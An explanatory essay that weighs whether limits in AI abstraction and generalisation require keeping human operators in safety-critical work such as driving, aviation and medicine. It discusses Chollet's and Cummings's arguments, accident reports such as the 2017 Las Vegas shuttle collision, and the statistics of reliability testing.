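# Whether limits in abstraction and generalisation keep AI from doing safety-critical jobs reliably

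## The claim and the terms it uses

Safety-critical work is work in which an error can directly kill or injure people or cause major damage. Common examples are driving, flying, controlling air traffic and diagnosing disease. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does parts of this work, and in some cities it drives taxis without a human driver. People disagree about how much more of this work AI can do, and much of the disagreement is about abstraction, the ability to extract a general rule or concept from particular cases and apply it to cases that look different.

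Sceptics claim that AI systems that cannot abstract can only help a human operator do more in a safety-critical job. They say that replacing the operator will take a breakthrough that gives machines the ability to abstract.

Cummings (2021) defended a version of this claim in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*. She wrote that AI could well assist people in safety-critical work, but that nobody should mistake this for an ability to replace them. "Abstract" and "replace" each have a strong and a weak sense, and how plausible the claim is depends a good deal on which senses the speaker has in mind.

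### Abstraction and memorised patterns

A driver who sees only a red edge and perhaps two letters of a stop sign behind a branch can still recognise it and stop, even if she has never seen a sign obscured that way. Her concept of a stop sign includes its shape, colour, purpose and usual location, so she can fill in the rest from a fragment. Cummings used the same example and wrote that a partly covered sign, though obvious to a person, becomes impossible for a computer-vision program to interpret.

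A program might identify the sign correctly without any such concept. Its makers could train it on thousands of photographs of overgrown stop signs until it reliably labels such pictures "stop sign". The driver and the program would then behave alike at this junction. They would behave differently only if the sign were covered by something unlike anything in the photographs, such as a bedsheet blown off a washing line.

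So a right answer proves little by itself. François Chollet, an AI researcher who has written on this problem since 2017, compares testing AI to examining a student who has memorised the past three years of exam questions, when only a new question can show whether he understands the subject. In *Future of AI*, a chapter of his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet gives an example from ChatGPT's first months. When users asked which was heavier, ten kilos of steel or one kilo of feathers, the chatbot answered that they weighed the same. A trick question comparing one kilo of each is common on the web, and the chatbot had reproduced the stock answer to it.

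Human abstraction extends well beyond signs and riddles. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, gave VentureBeat the example of a bridge. A model trained on labelled photographs of bridges can recognise new bridges, but it will not connect them with a log between two river banks, ants that span a gap with their bodies, or an attempt to bridge a social divide. She gave this example in the GPT-3 era, so it illustrates what abstraction is better than it shows what systems lack in 2026.

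Chollet divides the ability to abstract into acquiring abstractions and recombining them. Acquiring an abstraction means extracting a compact, reusable piece of structure from experience. Recombining means putting such pieces together on the spot to make sense of an unfamiliar case. He grants that deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, does a decent job of acquiring abstractions during training, but he argues that the classic models cannot recombine them at all. So even Chollet, one of the field's best-known critics, does not go as far as saying that AI cannot abstract.

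In a 2020 talk, which Palermo (2021) quotes at length in *Talk Review*, Chollet also distinguished two kinds of abstraction. One relies on resemblance, comparing instances by how close they lie to each other and merging the close ones into a prototype. The other relies on structure, noticing that two procedures have the same steps, whatever they operate on. Chollet said that deep learning excels at resemblance and has trouble with structure. Recognising a faded stop sign depends mostly on resemblance, while working out from a bare pole and a painted line that somebody has stolen the sign, and stopping anyway, is closer to structure.

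### How a trained model gets its behaviour

A machine-learning system learns its rules from examples, whereas a programmer writes the rules of ordinary software. *What is deep learning*, the opening chapter of Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, explains that this requires example inputs, the correct output for each, and a measure of how far the system's output is from the correct one. In deep learning the system is a neural network, a stack of layers that turn the input step by step into an output. What each layer does depends on numbers called weights, and a network can have tens of millions of them or far more.

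The weights start out random, so the output is useless at first. For each example, the training program computes an error score and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. After many passes over thousands of examples, the outputs are about as close to the correct ones as they can get. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are first trained the same way. Their correct output is the next word of an existing text, so nobody has to label the examples and the training set can be enormous.

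Nobody in this process tells the network what a stop sign is for. The network can learn to rely on any feature of the examples that lowers its error score, even one unrelated to the task. Mitchell and her colleagues examined a network that sorted photographs into those with animals and those without. It had learned to rely on blurred backgrounds, because the photographers had focused on the animals in the training pictures.

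The weights of a classic model stay fixed once training ends. Chollet compares such a model to a database that one can also query between its entries, because it gives a new input an output consistent with the training examples around it. This works well where the examples are close together, but where they are sparse the model can make strange errors. In Chollet's example, an image classifier labels a leopard-print sofa as a leopard.

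That describes deep learning until about 2024. Many newer systems also search through possible solutions, or adjust some of their weights, while they work on a problem. Chollet wrote that o3, a model that OpenAI previewed in December 2024, was the first to show signs of genuine fluid intelligence, the ability to handle problems for which one has no ready pattern. He added that it was very expensive to run and still failed on many puzzles that people find easy.

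### Local and extreme generalisation

Generalisation means performing well on cases that were not in the training data. Abstraction is supposed to make this possible. Chollet called abstraction "the engine through which you produce generalization" in the 2020 talk.

Chollet's first version of the distinction, in his 2017 Keras blog post *The limitations of deep learning*, contrasted local with extreme generalisation. Local generalisation is handling new cases very close to past data, and extreme generalisation is adapting to entirely new situations with little or no new data. His example was landing a rocket on the moon. A neural network would need thousands or millions of trial launches to find the right settings, whereas people worked out the physics and needed only one or a few attempts.

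Two years later, in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) added a level between the two poles. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every position does not generalise at all, because the game involves no uncertainty. An image classifier that distinguishes unseen cats from unseen dogs generalises locally. Broad generalisation covers every situation within one field of activity, including those the designers could not have foreseen. His examples were a car that can drive itself anywhere and a robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalisation covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. The only examples he knew of were living things, above all humans.

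A driver needs to handle whatever happens on roads, but doesn't need to be able to learn chemistry. If driving calls for only broad generalisation, then showing that a system lacks extreme generalisation does not show that it cannot drive. A car may need less than broad generalisation if its makers restrict its operating domain, the places, conditions and tasks for which they design it and regulators approve it. A taxi that stays in one mapped city and parks when it snows meets fewer surprises than a car that has to go everywhere.

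Chollet also distinguishes situations that are new to the system from those that are new to both the system and its developers. An engineer who expects flooded underpasses can write a rule for them, and the car will then handle its first flood correctly without having generalised in the stricter sense. Testing the claim requires situations that are new in both ways, so a novel situation here is one that differs from the training data and from what the designers planned for, in a way that matters for the right action. A motorcycle lying on its side in the lane after a crash may be novel in this sense, but a car in an unfamiliar shade of green is not.

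Brittleness is a different fault, though people often mention the two together. Kenneth Forbus, writing for the OECD, describes it as small changes in the input having dramatic effects. In one experiment that Cummings cites, four black and white stickers on a stop sign made a vision program read it as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit, though nothing about the situation had changed for a driver. Restricting the operating domain helps much less against brittleness than against novel situations, because a small change can occur even on a familiar street.

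### Multipliers and replacements

The operator is the person who does the job or supervises the machine, and who must act when the machine cannot. A multiplier lets one operator do more or better work but still needs the operator. A replacement does the job with no person ready to correct it in time.

Chollet, in *AI is cognitive automation, not cognitive autonomy*, sorts AI into three kinds. Cognitive automation means putting human abstractions into software, by writing rules or fitting a model to many examples, and using it for tasks that people normally do. He put nearly all current AI in this category. Cognitive assistance means using AI to help a person perceive, think and decide. It doesn't require a separate technology. An image generator that produces pictures is automation, but it becomes assistance when built into a designer's drawing program. Cognitive autonomy would mean artificial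 minds that set their own goals and adapt to circumstances their creators didn't anticipate, which he regarded as science fiction for the foreseeable future.

A multiplier is assistance in this scheme. Chollet treats driverless taxis as automation, the product of about $100 billion and years of engineering, able to handle a controlled subset of driving situations. So on his account, a machine that cannot adapt can replace a driver, provided that engineers have planned for nearly everything it will meet. This is hard to reconcile with his closing line, that AI is about making computers do more and "not replacing humans". The claim probably owes some of its appeal to an assumption Chollet does not make, that replacing an operator requires autonomy. If only an artificial mind could replace operators, their jobs would be secure for a long while.

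Autor and Manyika (2025), in *A Better Way to Think About AI*, similarly distinguish automation tools, such as dishwashers and automatic gearboxes, from collaboration tools, such as stethoscopes and chain saws, which they call force multipliers because they are useful only to someone with the relevant skill. They also describe an awkward case between the two, a machine that does the whole task until it meets a situation it can't handle. In June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disengaged as designed. The crew, startled and out of practice at flying by hand, put a sound aircraft into a stall from which it did not recover. By the definitions above, the autopilot was a multiplier because it depended on pilots, but it also left them badly placed to take over when it disengaged.

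Neither term is about headcount. Cummings mentions a robotic arm that can take over routine cockpit chores, which might free copilots to serve as captains and so nearly double the supply of crews. The arm would still be a multiplier, even though each aircraft would carry fewer pilots.

### What "safety-critical" does and does not imply

"Safety-critical" describes the consequences of an error, not the difficulty of the work. Keeping a car between two painted lines is easy enough that many cars do it automatically, yet a lapse can kill, whereas a mistake in a proof that took years to write injures nobody. Cummings gives the example of software that misunderstands a regional accent, an error that is a nuisance on a telephone menu but dangerous in a system on which lives depend. High scores on difficult examinations and failures on puzzles are therefore both weak evidence about fitness for safety-critical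 work.

A job also consists of several tasks. Air traffic controllers' main task is to prevent collisions, but they also keep traffic moving and help pilots avoid mountains and bad weather, according to Freethink's *Aerospace engineer explains why AI can't replace air traffic controllers*. Radiologists read scans and interpret them in light of medical histories and conversations. Autor and Manyika point out that CheXpert, a program for reading chest images, could not take in that other material, so it could not do the radiologist's job however well it read a scan. Equally, if one task in a job resists automation today, that is no reason to keep a person on all the others.

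### Three questions for the evidence

The claim runs together three propositions, and evidence for one may leave the others untouched.

The answer to whether current systems lack abstraction has been changing. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* described how that model turned unfamiliar game-like environments into compact symbolic models and wrote their mechanics down as logical rules. Chollet co-founded ARC Prize, a non-profit, to test for this ability, so the report carries some weight. However, it covers turn-based puzzles, not safety-critical settings such as roads or hospital wards.

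Reliability is how dependably a system performs as required. A reliable system works consistently, even under disturbance, and it fails in ways that people can foresee, with harm that stays within bounds. A system can be reliable without abstraction. A lift, for example, has no concepts, and people ride in it without an attendant. Nor does the ability to abstract guarantee reliability, since the crew of Flight 447 could abstract as well as anyone and still lost the aircraft. A lack of abstraction makes a system unreliable only if the job produces novel situations that the designers have not covered in some other way, and these come up often enough to push failures above the rate the job allows.

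That unreliability may call for an operator, who can help only if she notices the failure and corrects it in time. The alternative is a safe fallback, a state the system can enter when it cannot continue and that keeps the risk acceptable. A car that meets something it cannot classify can often pull over and stop. An airliner in mid-flight cannot, so the same software weakness may require an operator in an airliner but not in a car.

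## The argument that a human operator must remain

Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot, is an engineer who studies how people work with automated systems. Her 2021 article in AI Magazine is probably the fullest published case for keeping a human operator in safety-critical work. It starts from a distinction in cognitive science between two ways of making sense of the world.

### Bottom-up and top-down reasoning

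Bottom-up reasoning builds a picture of the world from what the senses or sensors take in, while top-down reasoning uses expectations to fill in what they miss. When snow covers part of a lane marking, a driver sees the snow and the visible pieces of line (bottom-up) and infers where the rest runs (top-down). Cummings pointed out that people do this almost instantly, without tens of thousands of practice examples.

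Her other example is the Kanizsa triangle, a drawing of three V shapes and three discs, each disc with a wedge missing. Most people see two overlapping triangles, although one of them has no drawn outline. She says a vision program would detect only the Vs and the incomplete discs.

Cummings argued that machine learning works only from the bottom up. The vision programs she described break an image into edges, where dark meets light, and learn which clusters of edges go with which label. They learn nothing about causes, which she considered critical for knowing what to do in a new situation. Engineers usually respond to a failure by collecting more examples of whatever the program got wrong. She compared this to putting a finger in a dyke, because every new sensor or operating condition requires more data.

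Top-down reasoning does not always require abstraction. A driver who takes this road every day may remember where the line runs, but on an unfamiliar road she needs a general idea of how lanes work. Most of the cases that matter to Cummings are like the unfamiliar road.

### Skill, rule, knowledge and expertise

Cummings extended a classification by the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen to work out which parts of a job need top-down reasoning. In 1983, Rasmussen had sorted human behaviour at work into three levels: skill, rule and knowledge. Cummings's *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (2014) added expertise as a fourth level. It also added uncertainty, which rises with each level as information becomes scarcer or less trustworthy. The driving examples below come from her 2021 article, and the others from the 2014 paper.

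| Rung | Driving example | Flying example | Her 2014 view of automating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill: practised, automatic control | Keeping a car between lane lines | Holding heading, altitude and airspeed | Best candidate, if the sensors are reliable |
| Rule: following a stored procedure | Detecting a stop sign and stopping before it | Looking up the procedure for an engine warning light | Possible, if the rules are well established and tested |
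| Knowledge: planning from a mental model | Recognising a stop sign behind vegetation | Choosing to ditch in the Hudson River in 2009 | Automation can filter and organise the data |
| Expertise: judgement when much is unknown | Making sense of several conflicting traffic signs | Drawing on experience of many past system failures | People reason better, with automation as a teammate |

The same task can require a higher level of reasoning when information gets worse. Stopping at a stop sign requires only rules while the sign is visible, but it requires knowledge once a branch covers the sign. Cummings accepted that most driving may need only the lower levels. She claimed only that some occasions call for top-down reasoning, and gave no figure for how many.

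She did think automation could replace people in some jobs. In 2014 she described driverless mining trucks that shuttle day and night between pick-up and drop-off points. They followed their routes so exactly that they wore ruts in the road, and engineers had to program in some variation. She also noted that nuclear reactors are highly automated because their rules come from basic physics and their sensors are reliable. In both cases the surroundings keep the work on the lower rungs.

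Having a person present does not guarantee expertise either, and Cummings thought the pilots of Flight 447 lacked it. The successful landing on the Hudson was partly due to automation. The captain chose to land on the river, while the computers trimmed the aircraft and calculated the ideal glide speed, which pilots find hard to hold by hand.

### The Las Vegas shuttle

On 8 November 2017, a driverless shuttle carrying passengers through downtown Las Vegas met a delivery truck backing into an alley. According to Cummings, the truck driver did not know the shuttle had no driver and expected it to back up and give him room, as another driver would have done. The shuttle had no rule for this and could not reverse, so the truck hit it. She argued that people resolve such encounters by negotiating, and that devising even a simple alternative plan was beyond machine learning for the foreseeable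 future.

Her source was the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle, Las Vegas, Nevada* (2019), which differs from her account in places. The truck driver told investigators that he knew the shuttle was automated and had seen it on test runs. He assumed that it would stop a reasonable distance away. Either end of the shuttle could serve as the front, so its failure to back away probably had more to do with its programming than its machinery.

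The shuttle's sensors detected the truck at 45 metres. It began to slow at 30 metres and stopped about 3 metres away, as its makers had programmed it to. The truck kept coming and touched it eleven seconds later, while the people on board waved at the driver. Nobody was hurt, and both vehicles stayed in service. Fortune (2017) reported that city officials wrote that the shuttle "did what it was supposed to do". The police cited the truck driver for improper backing.

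The shuttle followed its rules, as the officials said, but Cummings was right that the rules were inadequate. A competent driver with eleven seconds to spare would probably have sounded the horn or backed up. But the case is weak evidence for keeping an operator, because the shuttle had one. Its attendant, a former coach driver, pressed the emergency stop as a precaution. The shuttle had no steering wheel or pedals, and the hand-held controller he needed to move it or sound the horn was in a storage space at one end of the cabin. The NTSB listed as a contributing cause that he was not in a position to take manual control. Keolis, which ran the shuttle, afterwards told attendants to take the controller out at the start of each trip.

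### Assistance within reach, replacement out of reach

Cummings concluded that replacing people in safety-critical systems, unlike assisting them, is a step "exponential in difficulty", and that AI should not operate in such systems without significant human oversight. She thought real progress required a breakthrough in reasoning about context and causes, and she did not expect that to come from combining machine learning with hand-written rules. She thought, however, that slow driverless shuttles in protected environments might be worth having even with flaws.

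In the same article, Cummings makes a separate argument about maturity. She put driverless cars at level 6 of NASA's nine-level scale of technology readiness, which requires a prototype demonstrated in a relevant environment. Level 7 requires a demonstration in a realistic environment, and in 2021 the cars still could not work reliably in rain, in snow or when the sun was low. Engineers might fix such problems with ordinary development and testing, but that would not supply a missing form of reasoning. The cars' failure to reach level 7 by 2021 is therefore weak support for her deeper claim.

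Cummings has not softened her position since. In *Systems Engineering & Safety-Critical AI*, she wrote of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, "Never in safety-critical systems". In a September 2026 *Q&A* with Physics Today, she said that no car today is truly self-driving, because remote operators are "babysitting" all of them.

The argument uses "operator" broadly, covering both a safety driver, who has to brake within a second or so, and a remote worker, who may only have to tell a stationary car how to get around an obstacle and could not prevent an imminent crash. A car that needs help only after it has stopped safely has replaced the driver in preventing crashes, even though it still needs a person to finish some of its trips.

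### The argument in steps

Cummings did not number her premises, but her reasoning comes down to this:

1. Safety-critical jobs contain novel situations.
2. Handling a novel situation correctly takes abstraction.
3. Current AI systems lack abstraction.
4. The harm from the situations they mishandle is more than people should tolerate.
5. So a human operator must remain.

Hardly anyone disputes that novel situations keep arising after engineers have finished a system. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Cummings described a Cruise robotaxi that ran into the back of an articulated bus in March 2023. The car's software had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of a normal bus and had rejected correct data from the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. But anyone arguing that a human operator must remain also needs to say how often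 such situations arise, because a job that produces one every hour is very different from a job that produces one every ten years.

Handling unforeseen situations may not always require abstraction. A car can brake for a wardrobe that has fallen off a lorry without identifying it as a wardrobe. A rule to stop for anything solid in the way covers many objects that no engineer has thought of, but it fails when stopping is the wrong response. In June 2022, a self-driving Cruise car was turning left when its software predicted that an oncoming Prius would turn too, although the Prius was going too fast to make the turn. The Cruise car braked in the middle of the intersection and the Prius hit it, injuring passengers in both cars.

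The claim that current AI systems lack abstraction dates from 2021. In September 2026, ARC Prize reported on a model that wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games, which is one reason to test the claim again.

People have to agree on how much harm to tolerate. In the National Academies' workshop proceedings *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Cummings described safety as a social construct of agreed levels of acceptable risk. For cars, she asked on the podcast The Deep View only for "slightly better than your average human driver". By that standard, step 4 compares two rates of harm, and one cannot find either rate just by thinking about how machines reason.

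The argument also assumes that the operator would prevent the harm. Cummings herself has collected much of the evidence against this. Several Tesla owners died because they were not paying attention while the car's driver-assistance system was on and did not realise that it still needed their judgement. Her group also measured people's brain activity during four hours of simulated driving and found that, on average, it dropped after about 20 minutes, even when they were doing the driving themselves.

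The design of a system can make this worse. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was not paying attention. In *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications* (2023), Cummings wrote that the designers had chosen not to alert the driver when the vision system struggled to identify a potential threat, and had given the car no way to detect a distracted driver. She calls this a latent functionality gap, in which designers overestimate the AI and people then have to step in unexpectedly without the time or resources to do so.

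### What the argument needs, in numbers

A simple calculation helps to show where the argument is incomplete. The calculation is not Cummings's, and all the numbers in it are invented.

Harm per hour = rate of novel situations × share mishandled × share of mishandled cases that end in harm

Suppose a driverless delivery van meets a novel situation once every 100 hours, mishandles 20 percent of these situations, and injures somebody in 5 percent of the cases it mishandles. That gives 0.01 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.0001 injuries per hour, or one every 10,000 hours. If the public will accept at most one injury every 100,000 hours, the van is ten times too dangerous, and its makers could try several remedies.

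| Remedy (invented numbers) | Novel situations | Share mishandled | Share ending in harm | One injury every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 per 100 hours | 20% | 5% | 10,000 hours |
| Better abstraction | 1 per 100 hours | 2% | 5% | 100,000 hours |
| Much narrower operating domain | 1 per 1,000 hours | 20% | 5% | 100,000 hours |
| Very good safe fallback | 1 per 100 hours | 20% | 0.5% | 100,000 hours |
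| Somewhat narrower domain and a fair fallback | 1 per 400 hours | 20% | 2% | 100,000 hours |
| Operator who prevents 90% of the harm | 1 per 100 hours | 20% | 0.5% | 100,000 hours |
| Operator who prevents 50% of the harm | 1 per 100 hours | 20% | 2.5% | 20,000 hours |

Better abstraction lowers only the share of situations that the van mishandles. A narrower operating domain makes novel situations rarer. The Las Vegas shuttle, for example, ran on a mapped 0.6-mile loop with only right turns, and its licence ruled out highways, residential areas, fog, snow and ice. A safe fallback makes mishandled situations less likely to end in harm. Nevada required applicants to affirm on its permit form that a vehicle with no operator inside could reach a "minimal risk condition" if its technology failed, which could mean just a complete stop.

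Like the fallback, an operator lowers the share that ends in harm, so she is an alternative to it, though she may be a poor one if she is inattentive. Even if the first four steps of the argument are true of this van, its makers could still reach the target with no operator and no gain in abstraction. The conclusion follows only if an operator would meet the target and no acceptable restriction or fallback would. Both conditions are more likely to hold for an airliner than for a slow shuttle on a fixed loop, which is close to the case Cummings herself allowed for.

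The best defence of her argument is that the three quantities are not independent. Something has to trigger a fallback, and a system that misreads a situation without detecting any uncertainty will carry on. Cummings wrote in 2023 that the models behind chatbots cannot assess whether their own estimates are good enough. If recognising when to stop requires understanding, then a lack of abstraction also raises the share of mishandled cases that end in harm.

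The collision with the articulated bus suggests that this is only sometimes true. The software's estimate was badly wrong, but the lidar had picked up the bus, and a crude rule to brake for any large object the lidar detects at close range would probably have stopped the car. Such a rule would presumably also cause more false alarms. Some cars already brake hard for no obvious reason, which is called phantom braking. By May 2022, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, had received 758 complaints about it from owners of two Tesla models.

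Stopping can also shift the harm to other people. Stationary robotaxis have blocked roads in San Francisco, sometimes for hours, and kept emergency vehicles out. According to Cummings, Waymo's robotaxis caused gridlock during a power cut there in December 2025, when they stopped to wait for their remote operators. An average rate per vehicle obscures such failures, because one event stops a whole fleet at once. A calculation for a real fleet would have to count a delayed ambulance as harm.

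Narrowing the domain also leaves part of the job undone. If the van avoids nine-tenths of novel situations by avoiding half the city's streets, somebody still has to deliver to those streets. Cummings's conclusion could then hold for those streets but not for the rest of the job.

The formula also leaves out harm in ordinary situations. A programming error can injure someone on a familiar road in clear weather, even if the software is good at abstraction.

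### People make mistakes too

One objection is that human drivers also mishandle novel situations. A person may handle them much better than the van and still cause as much harm. To use invented numbers again, suppose a human driver mishandles only 5 percent of the van's novel situations but drives faster, so that 20 percent of the mishandled ones injure somebody. The result is also one injury every 10,000 hours.

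Advocates of driverless cars often cite an NHTSA statistic as evidence that drivers cause 94 percent of crashes. Cummings replied that this takes the statistic out of context. NHTSA called the driver's error the last event in a chain and said readers should not interpret it as the cause of the crash. Poor lighting or bad road design may come earlier in the chain, and would remain without the driver.

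Her main reply to the objection is that machines make different kinds of errors. A driver's mistake comes at the end of the chain of events, but a programmer's comes at the beginning and stays hidden, which makes it much harder to deal with. Failures are also hard to predict. She wrote that a self-driving car can handle the same stretch of road differently at different times of day, perhaps because the sun's angle has changed.

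*AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) makes a similar argument about language models. People have had a long time to build safeguards against their usual mistakes. Casinos rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do the same task for too long, and hospital staff write on a patient's limb so that the surgeon operates on the correct one. Human mistakes also tend to cluster, and someone who is bad at calculus will often admit not knowing the answer. Schneier and Sanders wrote that language models make mistakes at seemingly random times, on any topic, and without signalling that they don't know the answer.

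Errors that differ in kind from a human driver's are harder to foresee, though that difference does not make them more frequent or more deadly. An examiner can learn a good deal from a short driving test because people who pass it usually cope with much that the test leaves out, but nobody can assume the same of new software. A fault in shared software may also be in every car of a fleet, though a single correction can reach them all.

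However, strange errors are an awkward reason for keeping an operator, because a supervisor catches mistakes largely by knowing where to expect them. If a system fails at random and gives no sign of uncertainty, she has to watch it all the time, and the simulator study that Cummings described to Physics Today suggests that her attention would soon fade. Schneier and Sanders drew a different lesson, that people should confine AI decision-making to applications that suit its actual abilities. For a vehicle, that would mean a narrower operating domain.

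## How reliable the work must be and what testing can prove

Restricting the conditions in which a machine operates may be enough to make it safe for one job but help little with another. Four properties of a job explain most of the difference: how often people will tolerate a failure, how much time there is to react to one, whether there is a safe fallback, and how often novel situations arise. The ability to abstract is directly relevant only to the last of these.

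### Six tasks compared

Aviation has the best-known numerical target. European certification guidance limits each catastrophic failure condition to an average of one occurrence per billion flight hours, according to the training firm Sassofia (2024). A failure condition is one thing that can go wrong, such as the loss of all pitch control. Sassofia explains that a catastrophic one should be so unlikely that nobody expects it to happen during the operational life of all aeroplanes of one type.

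The International Federation of Airworthiness allows one accident per 10 million flight hours from all of an aircraft's systems together. It assumes that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, and allows each a hundredth of the total, or one occurrence per billion hours. This limit is strict but not absurd, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a one-in-ten chance of a given failure, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) noted in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*.

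Engineers measure the reliability of a reactor protection system differently, by its failures per demand, because it acts only when the reactor gets into trouble and has to be shut down. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four integrity levels. At the strictest level, a function may fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands, according to Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*. The nuclear industry has its own standards, so this range is only a point of comparison for a reactor.

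The usual benchmark for driving is human drivers' safety record. NHTSA estimated that 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles. The rate for the first quarter of 2026 was 0.99, according to NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026).

The US Federal Aviation Administration once required a key computer in a planned air traffic control system to be unavailable for no more than 3 seconds a year. Littlewood and Strigini, who cite this figure, warned that availability is an incomplete measure because some incorrect outputs are more dangerous than a long outage. This matters for AI because a system can produce incorrect outputs while it is still running.

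For anaesthesia and screening, the natural benchmark is how well clinicians do the same work. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that surgeons fail quite often at some of the tasks proposed for robots, so even a moderately dependable robot might reduce the risk. The entries on time, fallback and novelty in the table below are rough judgements.

| Task | Target or benchmark | Time to react | Safe fallback | Novel situations |
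|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight-critical function | 1 catastrophic failure per billion flight hours | Often under a second near the ground | None in the air except backup systems | Rare |
| Reactor protection | Failures per demand; strictest IEC 61508 range is 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Seconds | Shutdown, though cooling must continue | Rare |
| Driving | 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles (US, 2025) | A second or two | Usually, by stopping | Common |
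| Air traffic control | 3 seconds of unavailability a year for one key computer | Seconds to minutes | Partial, since aircraft still have to land | Fairly common |
| Anaesthesia | Anaesthetists' own record | Seconds to minutes | Partial, since the patient still needs to breathe | Fairly common |
| Screening for disease | Clinicians' own rate of missed disease and false alarms | Usually days | Referral to a clinician | Occasional |

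The targets are closer together than they look. At an average of 30 miles an hour, 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles is about one death per 3 million hours of driving. A single failure condition in an aircraft has to be about 300 times rarer, but the allowance for all the aircraft's systems together, one accident per 10 million hours, is only about three times stricter. (An airliner accident can of course kill hundreds of people.)

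The argument for keeping an operator looks strongest for air traffic control and anaesthesia, where novel situations come up regularly, nobody can simply stop the work, and a person often has time to think. It is weaker for a flight-control computer that must correct the aircraft many times a second, because no operator could step in that quickly. It is also weaker for screening, because a program can pass a doubtful scan to a clinician and no one acts on it in the meantime.

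### What a failure-free test shows

Setting a target is easy compared with showing that a system meets it. The simplest evidence is a long test in which nothing fails. Suppose that a system fails at a constant average rate r, measured per mile, per hour or per demand. The chance that it gets through n units of testing without a failure is about e^(−rn). To find how long the test must be, set that chance to 5 percent:

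e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, and n ≈ 3/r

If the true failure rate were r or worse, a test of this length would produce at least one failure 95 percent of the time. An engineer who sees no failures can therefore claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below r.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this to cars. The US death rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and 3 divided by that rate is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's self-driving fleet then had 55 vehicles and had covered about 1.3 million miles in six years.

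| Target | Failure-free testing needed | How long that takes |
|---|---|---|
| 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles | About two months with 100 cars |
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 12.5 years with 100 cars |
| 1 failure in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands | Three weeks at one test a minute |
| 1 failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | 34 years with 10,000 units running nonstop |
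| 1 failure in a trillion hours | 3 trillion hours | 34,000 years with 10,000 units running nonstop |

The last target is not fanciful. Littlewood and Strigini cite it as the requirement for a safety-critical processor in urban trains.

All these figures assume a perfect record. If one person died during the test, the cars would need to drive about 435 million miles to support the same claim. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to measure its death rate to within 20 percent. If the rate matched that of human drivers, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, during which about 96 people would die. Their 100 cars would take 400 years to drive that far.

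Testing can show fairly soon that a fleet injures fewer people than human drivers do, but it takes far longer to show that the fleet kills fewer. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) concluded that accurate measurement might be impossible until many driverless cars were already on the roads. Waymo's robotaxis have since driven far more miles than any test fleet of 2016, mostly while carrying ordinary passengers.

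The benchmark must also fit the operating domain. Kalra and Paddock used the national rate, which includes motorcycles and heavy lorries, because they were considering cars that could drive anywhere. A self-driving taxi that never leaves the mapped streets of one city should be compared with human drivers on those streets, which changes the required mileage.

### Why more testing does not close the gap

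In 1993, two papers argued that testing could not establish the reliability that the most critical software needs, one by Littlewood and Strigini and the other by Butler and Finelli of NASA. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* took as its target a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a single test unit would run for an average of more than a million years before failing, and 10,000 units tested together would run for an average of 114 years before the first failure. Such systems are so expensive that testers could rarely afford more than ten.

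According to Littlewood and Strigini, an observer who knows nothing about a program beforehand and then sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only even odds of lasting another 1,000 hours, and a one in ten chance of lasting another 9,000. To give it even odds of lasting another billion hours, the observer would need to have already seen it run for a billion without failing.

Fixing each fault as it appears brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to surface first. Littlewood and Strigini gave data from a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. In another set of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A repair can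 also introduce a new fault, so strictly speaking the failure-free period starts again after each repair.

Butler and Finelli extended the improvement curves of six experimental programs to see how long such debugging would take. Even if the programs kept improving exactly along those curves, just finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Another way to make software more reliable is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let them vote. This helps, but much less than it would if the versions' errors were independent. If each of three versions gave a wrong answer once in a million inputs, and their errors were independent, two would be wrong together only about three times in a trillion. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and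 failed together far more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder than others, so a case that one programmer gets wrong is more likely to be one that another gets wrong too.

Testing also cannot settle whether the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagined versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million. Testers would probably see no joint failure in a century, and might conclude that the system was hundreds of times more reliable than it was.

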